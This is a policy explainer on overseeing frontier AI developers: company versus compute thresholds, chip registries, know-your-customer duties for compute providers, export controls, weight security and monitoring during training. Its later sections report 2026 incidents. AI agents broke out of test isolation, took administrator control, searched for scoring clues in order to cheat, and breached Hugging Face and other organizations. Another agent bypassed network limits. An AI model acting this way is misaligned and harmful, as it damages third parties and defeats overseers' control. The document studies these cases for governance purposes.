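Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the company. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced, general AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They count only five to ten American firms at the frontier.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take financial regulation as their model because they think AI developers are more like banks than drug manufacturers. The US government regulates drugs one at a time, because what a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory does not usually make that pill riskier. A bank's products change constantly, and a failure in its internal controls can suddenly make a safe product dangerous, so many of the rules apply to the bank itself.

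Some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might guard a powerful new training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. An employee might sabotage the systems that monitor safety. Or a company might have one model that is very good at acting on its own but lacks knowledge of how to make pathogens, and a weaker model that has this knowledge. Each might pass its own evaluation but be dangerous when used with the other.

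Covering the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and update their models, so a rule that requires a report for each new one has to specify how much change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in the systems it was training, storing or running, and report major decisions in between. This duty would cover o3-mini, because OpenAI made it, and the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face breach. It would also cover research that a count of training operations misses. Epoch AI reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, and much less to final training runs and serving customers.

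A company could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that banking and labor law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to notice in such a small industry. The FRONTIER Act assigns its heavier duties by company size, and it counts a developer together with its affiliates.

Size is harder to define. A discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 set the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Revenue alone would miss a well-funded start-up with little to sell yet. The July bill added a threshold for AI spending, but the heavier duties apply only to developers that meet both, so one with almost no revenue could still avoid them.

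The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far too small to be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this but argue that the leading companies would still need special oversight, because new dangers are likely to appear there first. They admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. A compute threshold has much the same weakness, because large training runs cost a lot of money. If a small company can produce a dangerous model cheaply, for example by fine-tuning an open-weight one, both thresholds are likely to miss it. The main advantage of a company threshold is that it covers the small models and internal activities of large developers.

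A law could also combine the methods by covering the whole company once it has trained one model above 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this a sensible intermediate step. It would keep the early warning that compute provides and still cover o3-mini if OpenAI had trained any other model above that threshold.

### Who can move the threshold

Any compute threshold set in law will need to change, and there are reasons to move it in either direction. MIRI argued that better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Cheaper chips let more companies afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, but they don't make that model any more dangerous. The amount of computing a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, so a $70 million run would cost about $35 million two years later. Raising the threshold would spare smaller companies from oversight and reduce the overseer's work, but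 Heim and Koessler warn that society would then be accepting more risk. They see a better reason to raise it if experience shows that models just above the threshold are harmless.

Executive Order 14110 let the Commerce Department raise or lower its thresholds, and the AI Act lets the European Commission do the same. The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise thresholds but not lower them. The bill directs the Under Secretary to choose the level that best separates models that present catastrophic risk from those that do not, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. But those advances are the main reason to lower the threshold. If the Under Secretary found that models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations had become dangerous, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover them. Reversing a mistaken increase would probably also require a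 new law.

Giving an agency the power to raise the computing threshold, but not lower it, has advantages. Companies below the threshold can plan without worrying that the agency will suddenly include them, and Congress still decides whether to expand federal control. This power also suits the problem that Kumar and Manning forecast, in which the number of covered models outgrows the overseer's capacity. But it does not address capable models that need less computing, and judging by GPT-5 and o3-mini, that problem seems at least as pressing.

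How quickly regulators update a threshold also matters. Heim and Koessler recommended that regulators review it at least every couple of months. The FRONTIER Act requires a review at least every two years, and an increase in the threshold could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. If the largest training runs keep growing about fourfold a year, they will be about sixteen times as large two years after a review.

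A law could avoid much of this delay by tying the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest run would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which would give the overseer a fairly steady workload. However, one enormous run could raise the threshold above every other developer's models without making any of them safer. Heim and Koessler would therefore let regulators adjust even an automatic threshold.

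## What would an overseer do about computing hardware?

A compute threshold is only useful if the overseer can find out who is using that much computing. Chips are a good place to start because they are physical objects that few companies can make. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists, notes that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Large clusters are also fairly easy to detect, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm. An overseer could follow the chips from the factory to the data center and then find out who is using them and for how long.

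### Counting chips and clusters

Chipmakers and distributors would first report how many chips they sold, to whom and for which site, and anyone who resold the chips would report that too. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) call this a chip registry in *Governing Through the Cloud*. The overseer could compare the seller's report with the buyer's, and both with the factory's output. If a batch disappeared, the totals would not match, but the overseer would still have to find the chips.

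A registry is of little use if nobody acts on it. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company that was a major customer of the chip designer Nvidia, was accused of helping supply restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months. The case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers had contacted the agents. Commerce did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named, until November 23, 2026.

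The overseer would next register clusters. Each owner would report where its cluster is and how much computing it can do. The overseer can check this against chip sales and against electricity records, which come from a utility with no stake in the AI project. An H100, Nvidia's leading chip in 2024, draws up to 700 watts, so 60,000 of them can draw about 42 megawatts before cooling. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers would have to disclose both their chip imports and their power use.

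Executive Order 14110 set the threshold for registering a computing cluster at 10^20 operations per second. Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days. At the precision then common in training, an H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second, so this cluster would peak at about 6 × 10^19, below the threshold. Its owner could therefore train a model large enough to require reporting without having to register the cluster. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the order's threshold would miss some clusters capable of frontier training, but they consider it useful for identifying the main companies.

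### Knowing the customer

A register of clusters tells the overseer who owns the chips, but the owner may be renting them to someone else. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government make providers check their largest customers, as banks must. Their scheme would work like this:

1. The government sets a threshold in total operations, initially at about the amount used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. One estimate put the cost of that training at $50 million.
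2. The provider adds up each customer's computing from the chip-hours it already records for billing. It sets warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold.
3. A customer approaching the threshold supplies proof of incorporation, the names of its directors and a general description of its project. It also names its beneficial owners, meaning people who hold at least 25% of the company or exercise substantial control over it. The provider checks these details against government registries.
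4. The provider keeps records and reports customers that fit a "high-risk" profile defined by the government. Warning signs could include unclear funding, close ties to a country of concern, or a request for far more computing than leading models normally need.
5. If a customer reaches the threshold before the checks are complete, the provider ends its access.

Egan and Heim expect the burden to be small because most customers will use either far less computing than the threshold or far more. An order worth tens of millions of dollars usually goes through a sales team, so the provider knows about it in advance. The count will include some harmless work, since a developer's experiments and failed attempts can bring its total to two to four times what the final training run uses. This seems acceptable for an identity check, because a customer that exceeds the threshold by experimenting can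 continue after filling in forms.

Checking the providers is harder. From 1972 to 1985, US banks largely ignored their duty to report large cash transactions because regulators did not enforce it. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Customers then began splitting their deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, and others hid behind shell companies. Egan and Heim therefore want substantial fines for deliberate violations, and suggest spot checks and rewards for employees who report violations. They also warn that the government would at first know much less about the technology than the companies it supervised.

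### What a provider can tell without reading the data

Heim and colleagues give compute providers four roles, and the identity check is only part of them. As a *securer*, the provider protects the building, the machines and the network, and keeps customers' jobs separate. These defenses work against most opportunistic thieves if the customer also protects its own accounts. They are almost certainly too weak to stop state-backed hackers, so Heim and colleagues propose higher standards for sites that can train frontier models.

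As a *record keeper*, the provider stores information on who used which chips and when. It does most of this already, and the records can help investigators after an incident. As a *verifier*, it compares the records with what the customer has declared. It has to do this deliberately, because it could keep the bills for a 10^26-operation run for years without noticing that the developer had never reported the run. As an *enforcer*, it limits or ends a customer's access.

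Verification is the difficult role, because cloud companies promise not to look at their customers' code or data. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and studied the privacy policies of several to learn what information the companies can still see.

| Information | What it shows | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Who claims to be renting | Much of it |
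| Type and number of chips, hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the job resembles training, and roughly how large it is | In part, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | A closer estimate of both | In part, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data and settings | What the model is and what it learned from | The provider normally can't see these |

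A provider can calculate an upper limit on the size of any training run from the bills alone. The measurements of power and traffic help it work out what the customer was doing. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips stay busy at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the internet. A model serving the public, by contrast, has to receive requests and send back answers over the internet.

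Software can learn to recognize these patterns. In one test on data from more than 3,000 AI jobs, it identified with 95% accuracy which of ten model designs a job used. Heim and colleagues doubt that a commercial data center would get the same result, because researchers had run most of the test jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Even at 95%, a provider that classified 200 large jobs a year would get about ten wrong, and some of those mistakes could lead to investigations of innocent customers. Customers could also change their jobs to fool the software. Heim and colleagues therefore propose having customers declare what they are doing, then using the software to decide which declarations need a closer look.

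These measurements leave out some of the facts an overseer most wants, such as whether a developer tested its model for dangerous abilities and which data it trained the model on. A provider could count the operations in a run, for example, but it would not know whether Executive Order 14110's lower threshold for biological models applied, because that depended on the training data.

### Why one body has to add up the reports

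For a very large training job, the developer would notify the overseer before starting, and each provider would confirm how much computing it had supplied. One provider's figure may not show that a run is large enough to report. If a developer spread a run of 3 × 10^26 operations evenly over four providers, each would supply 7.5 × 10^25 operations, which is below a reporting line of 10^26. If the developer didn't report the run, all four providers could follow the law and the overseer would still not learn of it. Only combining the providers' figures would show that the run was over the line and that the developer should have reported it.

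The warning levels that Egan and Heim suggest would help here if providers had to pass the warnings on. At 75% of the line, this customer would have triggered the 50% warning at every provider but not the 80% one. If the same work were split evenly over seven providers, each would see only about 4.3 × 10^25 operations and none would give a warning. So the overseer needs reports that begin well below the line, and it has to know who the customers are before it can add up their use across providers. Otherwise a developer could rent through four shell companies and appear as four unrelated customers.

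A developer can also split a run by using the four sites in turn, training for a month with one provider, saving the weights, and continuing somewhere else. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers record the speed of a customer's computing as well as the total, because a customer working at the pace of a frontier run may deserve attention before its total is large. Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves their clusters, which can show that machines elsewhere took part in the job.

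Providers could look for split runs themselves by comparing their customer lists. Egan and Heim point out that antitrust law may restrict this, because the providers are competitors. US authorities have accepted similar exchanges about cybersecurity threats, and cryptographic methods can let two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest. Reporting to a single public body seems simpler, since no provider would need to see another's customer list.

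### Inspections and cut-off orders

Inspectors could visit data centers to look for anything missing from the paperwork. They could count the chips, compare the count with the register, and see whether power use matched the reported activity. If they found several thousand unregistered chips, they would have evidence of a violation without reading any code. Heim and colleagues suggest random checks where the risk is low, further checks after a suspicious report, and continuous monitoring for the riskiest work.

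Visits matter most where the developer owns the hardware or has close ties to the company that does. Google builds its own data centers, and at the time of the study OpenAI worked closely with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google. A know-your-customer check adds little here, because the provider already knows the customer and both profit if the model succeeds. Heim and colleagues think this gives the two companies an unusually strong incentive to agree on false reports. They propose more outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and possibly a license for compute providers, with access to new chips depending on good conduct.

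When reports and inspections uncover a serious violation, the overseer could order the provider to cut off the customer. Closing an account is technically easy, and providers already do it when customers break their terms. Finding and stopping a particular model is harder, because the provider would have to look at the customer's code or data to recognize it, so an order would normally have to name a customer. The order should also go to every large provider, or the customer could move its saved weights and continue elsewhere.

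Cutting off a customer may shut down harmless services that run on the same account. The overseer could instead have the provider slow the job or limit the number of chips until the customer answers the overseer's questions, much as a bank delays a suspicious payment. Heim and colleagues also want formal rules on when a developer may lose access, and a way to appeal. The overseer could check that the provider had obeyed by looking at power use and billing records, and could send an inspector to a suspicious site.

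### Checks built into the chips

Some of this checking could move into the hardware. Many recent chips, including the H100, have a "trusted execution environment", a protected area designed so that even the data center's owner cannot read its contents. It can also produce a signed statement about the code that ran inside it. A developer might use this to prove that it had run a required safety test without giving the provider its model, which would fill some of the gaps in what a provider can see. In 2024, however, nobody had fully tested these methods in commercial use, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks the protection would probably not withstand every attack a state could mount.

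Location verification has the narrower purpose of checking whether a chip is still in the country where its buyer was supposed to put it. One method relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the number, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Kuala Lumpur can't be in mainland China. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area further.

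A smuggler can make a chip appear farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make the reply arrive faster than physics allows. The smuggler could try to extract the chip's secret key and answer from another machine, so the key needs strong protection. A chip that is switched off or disconnected from the network sends no reply. The overseer would have to investigate long silences, although an honest owner may have put the chip in storage.

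By late 2026, companies had begun to use location checks. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia announced it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips, shortly before its chief executive was due to testify in Congress. Because this is a company policy, Nvidia can decide which providers it covers and whether to keep it. Location checks also don't show who is using the chips. If a Chinese developer rents a cluster in Malaysia, the chips pass every check because they are where they should be.

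More ambitious features would record what a chip computes, or block any job that lacked approval. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says it would take a few years to develop such features and install them in enough of the world's chips. The most optimistic expert estimate is that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while other experts think it is impossible to build a system that rival states could rely on. An overseer starting work now would have to depend mainly on records and inspections.

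### Export controls and the defense bill

The US government has done more to keep advanced chips from China than to monitor American developers. Before November 2026, it required licenses to export these chips to about 40 countries, and to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were sent, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licenses worldwide, but the government never enforced it. Under that rule, operators approved to build data centers in many countries would have had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the US and certain allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

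On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security replaced it with a rule aimed at rental. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center that will provide a large amount of computing to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The Vanguard USA cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s. A cluster of that size is one-eightieth of the one in Heim and colleagues' estimate, so it would need nearly 20 years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. The rule therefore also restricts rentals far too small for frontier training.

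National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule addresses split contracts by applying its limit to one data center or to several "linked" ones that share computing or workloads. An operator that later starts renting its existing chips to a Chinese company above the limit needs permission at that point. Suppliers must obtain and keep records of how an overseas data center checks its customers and their owners. The rule also covers customers that train or provide models for Chinese companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If the data center refuses to provide information about its customer checks, the government presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use.

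These know-your-customer duties fall on a supplier that can refuse to sell. They also include some routine reporting. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a license, but companies headquartered in the US can receive them without one if they report every month. However, the checks concern who owns the customer, so an overseer would not learn from them that a company in California had begun training a frontier model.

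The rule may not survive a legal challenge. The Bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. The House has passed the bill, but it will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

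Other chip provisions could become law through the annual defense bill. As of November 23, 2026, a proposed Senate amendment would have banned exports of some of the most powerful chips to China and other countries, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The House version had no comparable restrictions. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version by 219 to 206 on July 22, and that a Senate vote to begin debate had failed on July 14.

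Lawmakers have also circulated language from four bills, including the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act. The Chip Security Act, in its original form, would require location verification for exported advanced chips. A House committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 to 2 in January. As introduced, it would require Commerce to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licenses, so that Congress could block them by resolution. The updated version would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. The Republican Speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both support adding chip restrictions to the defense bill. At the start of December, the provisions were still proposals, and Congress hoped to finish the defense bill by the end of the year.

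### Where hardware oversight is weakest

Smuggling is a serious problem for export controls but probably a smaller one for finding the largest training runs. To do a 10^26-operation run in three months, someone would have to smuggle tens of thousands of chips, bring them together and power them. A group that needs only a few hundred can hide more easily, and better algorithms increase what it can do with them. Governments may also allow far more chips through than smugglers could move. Lau and colleagues report that the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, according to licensing records released by a House committee. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipments of its H200, the chip it had permission to sell.

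US law partly reaches data centers abroad because American companies own many of them. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, most of them owned by US companies. If the US acted alone, customers who wanted privacy could move to providers elsewhere. Reporting on foreign customers may also conflict with local law. European courts have twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the US. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, and that government would share some of the information with the US.

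Training spread over many sites weakens any rule based on the size of one cluster. In 2024, Heim and colleagues wrote that large training runs needed chips in the same place, because the chips constantly exchange data. Regulators no longer rely on chips being in one place. The reporting rule that Commerce proposed in September 2024 dropped the requirement that a cluster be in a single data center, and the November 2026 rule counts linked sites together. The overseer must then show that two sites are linked, which it can do from network traffic if it can get the records.

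For American frontier developers, the most important gap probably arises when a developer owns its chips, because no outside provider can then check the customer, count the operations or cut off access. Hardware rules that rely only on cloud companies would therefore be least effective for some of the companies most likely to build a frontier model. The overseer can still use chip sales, electricity records and inspections, which don't depend on what the developer reports, but it would have to order the developer itself to stop a run.

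### Checking compliance between countries

If several countries agreed to limit or report large training runs, each would want to know whether the others were complying. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a fairly simple system in which a developer would notify its own government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider would confirm the notification before giving the developer access to the chips. At first the system would cover only large runs. Countries could later require developers to register and let only certified developers use large clusters.

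This system works if each government trusts the providers in the other countries. Rivals may not, since a government could order a domestic provider to confirm a false report. The brief describes several ways to reduce the need for trust:

- **Confidential computing.** Two sides agree on a piece of testing code that both can read. One supplies a model and the other supplies test questions, and each sees only the final result.
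- **Added meters.** Engineers attach tamper-detecting devices to existing hardware to measure power use and the traffic between chips. These show how busy the machines are, but not what they are computing.
- **Neutral data centers.** The parties jointly build and guard a site for sensitive computing.

Adding meters could be the quickest of these options for checking existing clusters, because nobody has to replace the chips. Neutral data centers would give inspectors better access, but a country would have to run valuable work in a building it only partly controlled. Each side would also need to inspect the equipment for backdoors that give another state secret access. Even accurate figures on the number of chips or their location may reveal military plans.

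Countries also need a reason to join. Heim and colleagues discuss a "club" in which the US and its allies sell advanced chips only to countries that adopt the oversight rules. This resembles international banking, where a country that ignores money-laundering standards risks losing access to the US financial system. The pressure would last only as long as the club's chips remained better than those available elsewhere, and the lost sales could weaken the American chip industry on which that pressure depends. Governments also agree much more widely on stopping money laundering than on the dangers of AI, and some may offer looser rules to attract data centers.

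## What would an overseer do while a model is being developed?

An overseer can infer from chip sales and electricity records that someone is probably training a large model. Those records can't show what the model can do, how well its developer protects it or whether it is breaking its restrictions. The overseer depends mostly on the developer for that information, though others can confirm parts of it.

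| Task | Evidence the overseer needs | Who produces it | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive notice before training | Planned compute, site and dates | Developer | The compute provider's records |
| Review the plan | Predicted abilities, planned tests and safeguards | Developer | Results from smaller models |
| Set and check weight security | A list of all copies, and of everyone with access | Developer | Inspections and simulated attacks |
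| Require tests during training | Results and full records of the tests | Developer or outside testers | Repeating the tests on a saved copy |
| Oversee internal use | What the model does, its permissions and any alerts | Developer | Logs and interviews with staff |
| Receive incident reports | A timeline, and the models and safeguards involved | Developer | The victims and outside investigators |
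| Order a pause | Signs of danger, then proof that work has stopped | Developer and outside testers | Records of the jobs running on the chips |

### Before the training run

The senators' framework called for notice before training. The notice should state the planned compute, the site and the model's purpose, but it should be required whatever that purpose is. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never meant to release was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. The model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public, but a rule requiring notice only for models intended for release would not have covered it.

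Developers should also give notice of large reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI started such runs for several research models in May and June 2026, and the first signs of trouble appeared in training in May. Under the quarterly reporting schedule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, a developer that planned and started a run between two reports might not have told the government until weeks after such signs appeared.

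To review the plan, the overseer needs to know what the developer expects the model to be able to do, which tests it will run and how it will respond to each result. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) argues that developers can do much of this work before the final training run. They would first work out how the model could cause harm and decide how much risk to accept. They would then set thresholds in pairs, one for the danger and one for the safeguard it requires. For example, a developer could commit to a certain level of security for the model's weights if the model solves half of a set of hacking tasks. When the results arrive, staff only have to look up what the company has already decided to do, which shortens delays during an expensive run. If the overseer has a copy of the plan, it will also notice when a company relaxes a threshold after a bad result.

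Such a plan depends partly on forecasts of the model's abilities, which remain unreliable even when developers extrapolate from smaller models. Misbehavior is probably even harder to forecast. When OpenAI went back over a training run that had contributed to the research model, it found that the model had tried to cheat more often as the run went on, for instance by searching for hidden files. Training had then reinforced the cheating. A reviewer could not have found this in the plan, but might have asked how the company would notice such cheating.

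### Protecting the weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND proposed five levels of weight security, each defined by the strongest attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | Several days and $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | Several weeks and $10,000 |
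| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten experts, several months and $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state hacking agency on a routine operation | A hundred experts, a year and $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | A thousand experts, several years and $1 billion |

A company with good ordinary security might reach the second level. To reach the third, it has to gather all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems, reduce how many people can access them, and guard against its own staff. The highest levels require isolated networks, specialized hardware and strict limits on how much data can leave the building. RAND did not think any company could reach the fifth level at the time, and expected that doing so would take years and require help from national security agencies.

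An overseer could set the required security level according to the model's abilities, so that a developer would need stronger protection before training went past a certain point. Checking that a developer meets the level is harder, because the level is a prediction about attacks that mostly haven't happened. Inspectors can confirm that the required measures exist, and the overseer can hire experts to attack the system, but it can't reproduce a billion-dollar operation by a foreign state.

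In July 2026, a kind of attacker appeared that doesn't fit the scale well. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that on July 19 its own models gained administrator control of one of its research clusters. The models resembled insiders because they were already working on the company's machines, but human insiders can't run as thousands of copies. The report doesn't describe a theft of weights, but it does show how hard it can be to account for every copy. By July 23, OpenAI's staff had reported that they had shut down everything using that family of research models and locked away the weights. They then found another saved version, which they shut down on July 29. A complete list of copies would be one of the easier things for an overseer to demand in advance.

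### Tests while training continues

Leading developers already plan to test their models during training as well as before and after release, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The developers' policies also set conditions under which they would halt development. An overseer could make these tests compulsory at set points, such as each time the training compute doubled. That rule alone would leave gaps in testing during reinforcement learning, which can change a model's behavior considerably while adding little to total compute. The overseer could also require tests at fixed intervals, before employees start using the model, and before the developer gives it access to new systems.

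The developer can save a copy of the model and test it while training continues. But the model will have changed by the time the results arrive, so the overseer has to choose between pausing training and relying on results from an earlier version. When the model may be near a threshold for a severe danger, it seems reasonable to make the developer wait for the results before continuing.

These tests can themselves be dangerous. To learn what a model can do, developers often turn off the safeguards that customers' versions have, and in a cybersecurity test they then ask the model to break into a computer system. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concludes that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system in which its models run.

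A public overseer would face this problem too. In an account of tests by outside organizations, OpenAI says that the UK government's AI Security Institute had GPT-5.6 Sol attack a simulated network, and that the model took two unsanctioned actions outside that network. The Institute had allowed live internet access to make the test resemble a real attack, but had not told the model exactly how it could use that access.

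### Three disclosures in 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several cases of models going beyond their permitted environment. In three of the disclosures, the companies explained in some detail what had happened during testing or training.

| | Stage | How the company found out | Time until public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | Internal cybersecurity tests, after warning signs in training | A security alert on July 19, three days after Hugging Face announced a breach | 10 days from the start of the breach, 8 weeks from the first warning sign that staff saw |
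| Breaches of three organizations (Anthropic) | Cybersecurity tests with an outside partner | A review of old test records on July 23 and 24 | At least three months from the earliest incident |
| Contact with an outside chatbot (OpenAI) | A training run on September 20 | A monitoring alert | About a week |

**Hugging Face.** OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran them as agents, programs that work through a task on their own, and intended to isolate them from one another and the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they were mostly looking for clues about how the test was scored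 so they could cheat. They believed OpenAI would check how they had reached their answers, but it didn't, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents accessing the internet against the rules. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on July 7, and agents began breaking into Hugging Face four days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed these and other signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July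 5 problem didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies did not discover until July 20 that they had been investigating the same credentials. OpenAI made its role public the following day and published its full report on August 26. If OpenAI had been required to report a model's forbidden internet access in late May, the overseer would have had about six weeks to act before the breach. The overseer might have dismissed the report, as OpenAI's own responders dismissed the June alert, but it could have asked, before testing resumed, what had changed.

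OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, affecting three organizations. The cause was a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did. In the most serious intrusion, the model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

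Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day it found the first signs. It notified the three organizations on July 27 and the public on July 30. The two organizations it reached had not noticed anything. An overseer that relied on complaints from victims would probably never have heard about these cases. Anthropic itself might not have found them without OpenAI's disclosure.

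Anthropic argues that its incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had good reason to think their targets were simulated. This is persuasive for the early part of each run, but less so for Claude Opus 4.7, which recognized in all four of its runs that the company it was attacking was real and continued anyway. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic hopes this reflects progress, but warns that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish that.

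**The September training run.** The third case caused little apparent harm, but it happened after OpenAI had strengthened its controls. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent in training had to find information in a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The model was another internal research model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The system was supposed to stop the run automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

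A license required only for release would not have applied to the Hugging Face breach or the other two cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in that breach, was already available to customers, but a release license would have been based on the protected version. OpenAI later found that the protections in ChatGPT, meaning the instructions and software that surround the model, could reduce its tendency to attack the systems around it in this test by a factor of more than 100. A model can therefore be dangerous in the laboratory even if it is fairly safe as a product, and an overseer that examines only the product won't see that danger.

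### Internal use and AI research

A model that has passed its tests can also misbehave when employees use it. On July 20, a day before disclosing its role in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI described how it had paused its own use of a new model after the model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. It built a new monitoring system, replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, and restored limited access. The system caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. In one of those, the model tried without a good reason to get into other employees' machines. An overseer might disagree with that rating, so it would need descriptions of the incidents as well as the company's count of serious ones.

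The overseer would also need to know how much of a model's internal use the developer monitors. Before July, OpenAI's automated monitors read the models' reasoning in many frontier training runs and in most of its employees' use of coding agents. They didn't run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI now requires them for all training and testing in which a model of at least GPT-5.6 Sol's ability can use tools. For models in the class of Astra, its more capable next model, it also requires them for all other use with tools. An overseer could check coverage without reading the company's research by comparing the list of jobs running on the company's chips with the list of monitored jobs.

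The governance framework that OpenAI publishes to comply with California and EU law focuses more on release than on development. OpenAI writes that its risk process applies to models it has deployed externally, and to internal deployment only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

Internal use becomes more important as models do more of the research that produces their successors, because a mistake or act of sabotage in training code or in the choice of training data may affect the next model. Models also do this research faster than people can review it. The Hugging Face incident is a small example of one model's misbehavior helping another. On July 19, agents running a different research model found material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems and used it to regain administrator access without repeating the original break-in.

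An overseer could require separate approval before a model may change training code, start large training runs or evaluate its own successor. Developers would probably object that this slows down their most valuable work. A narrower rule could let the model propose such changes but require a person to approve the largest ones. The overseer would then have to check that the approvers had time to understand the changes.

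### Reports, alerts and pauses

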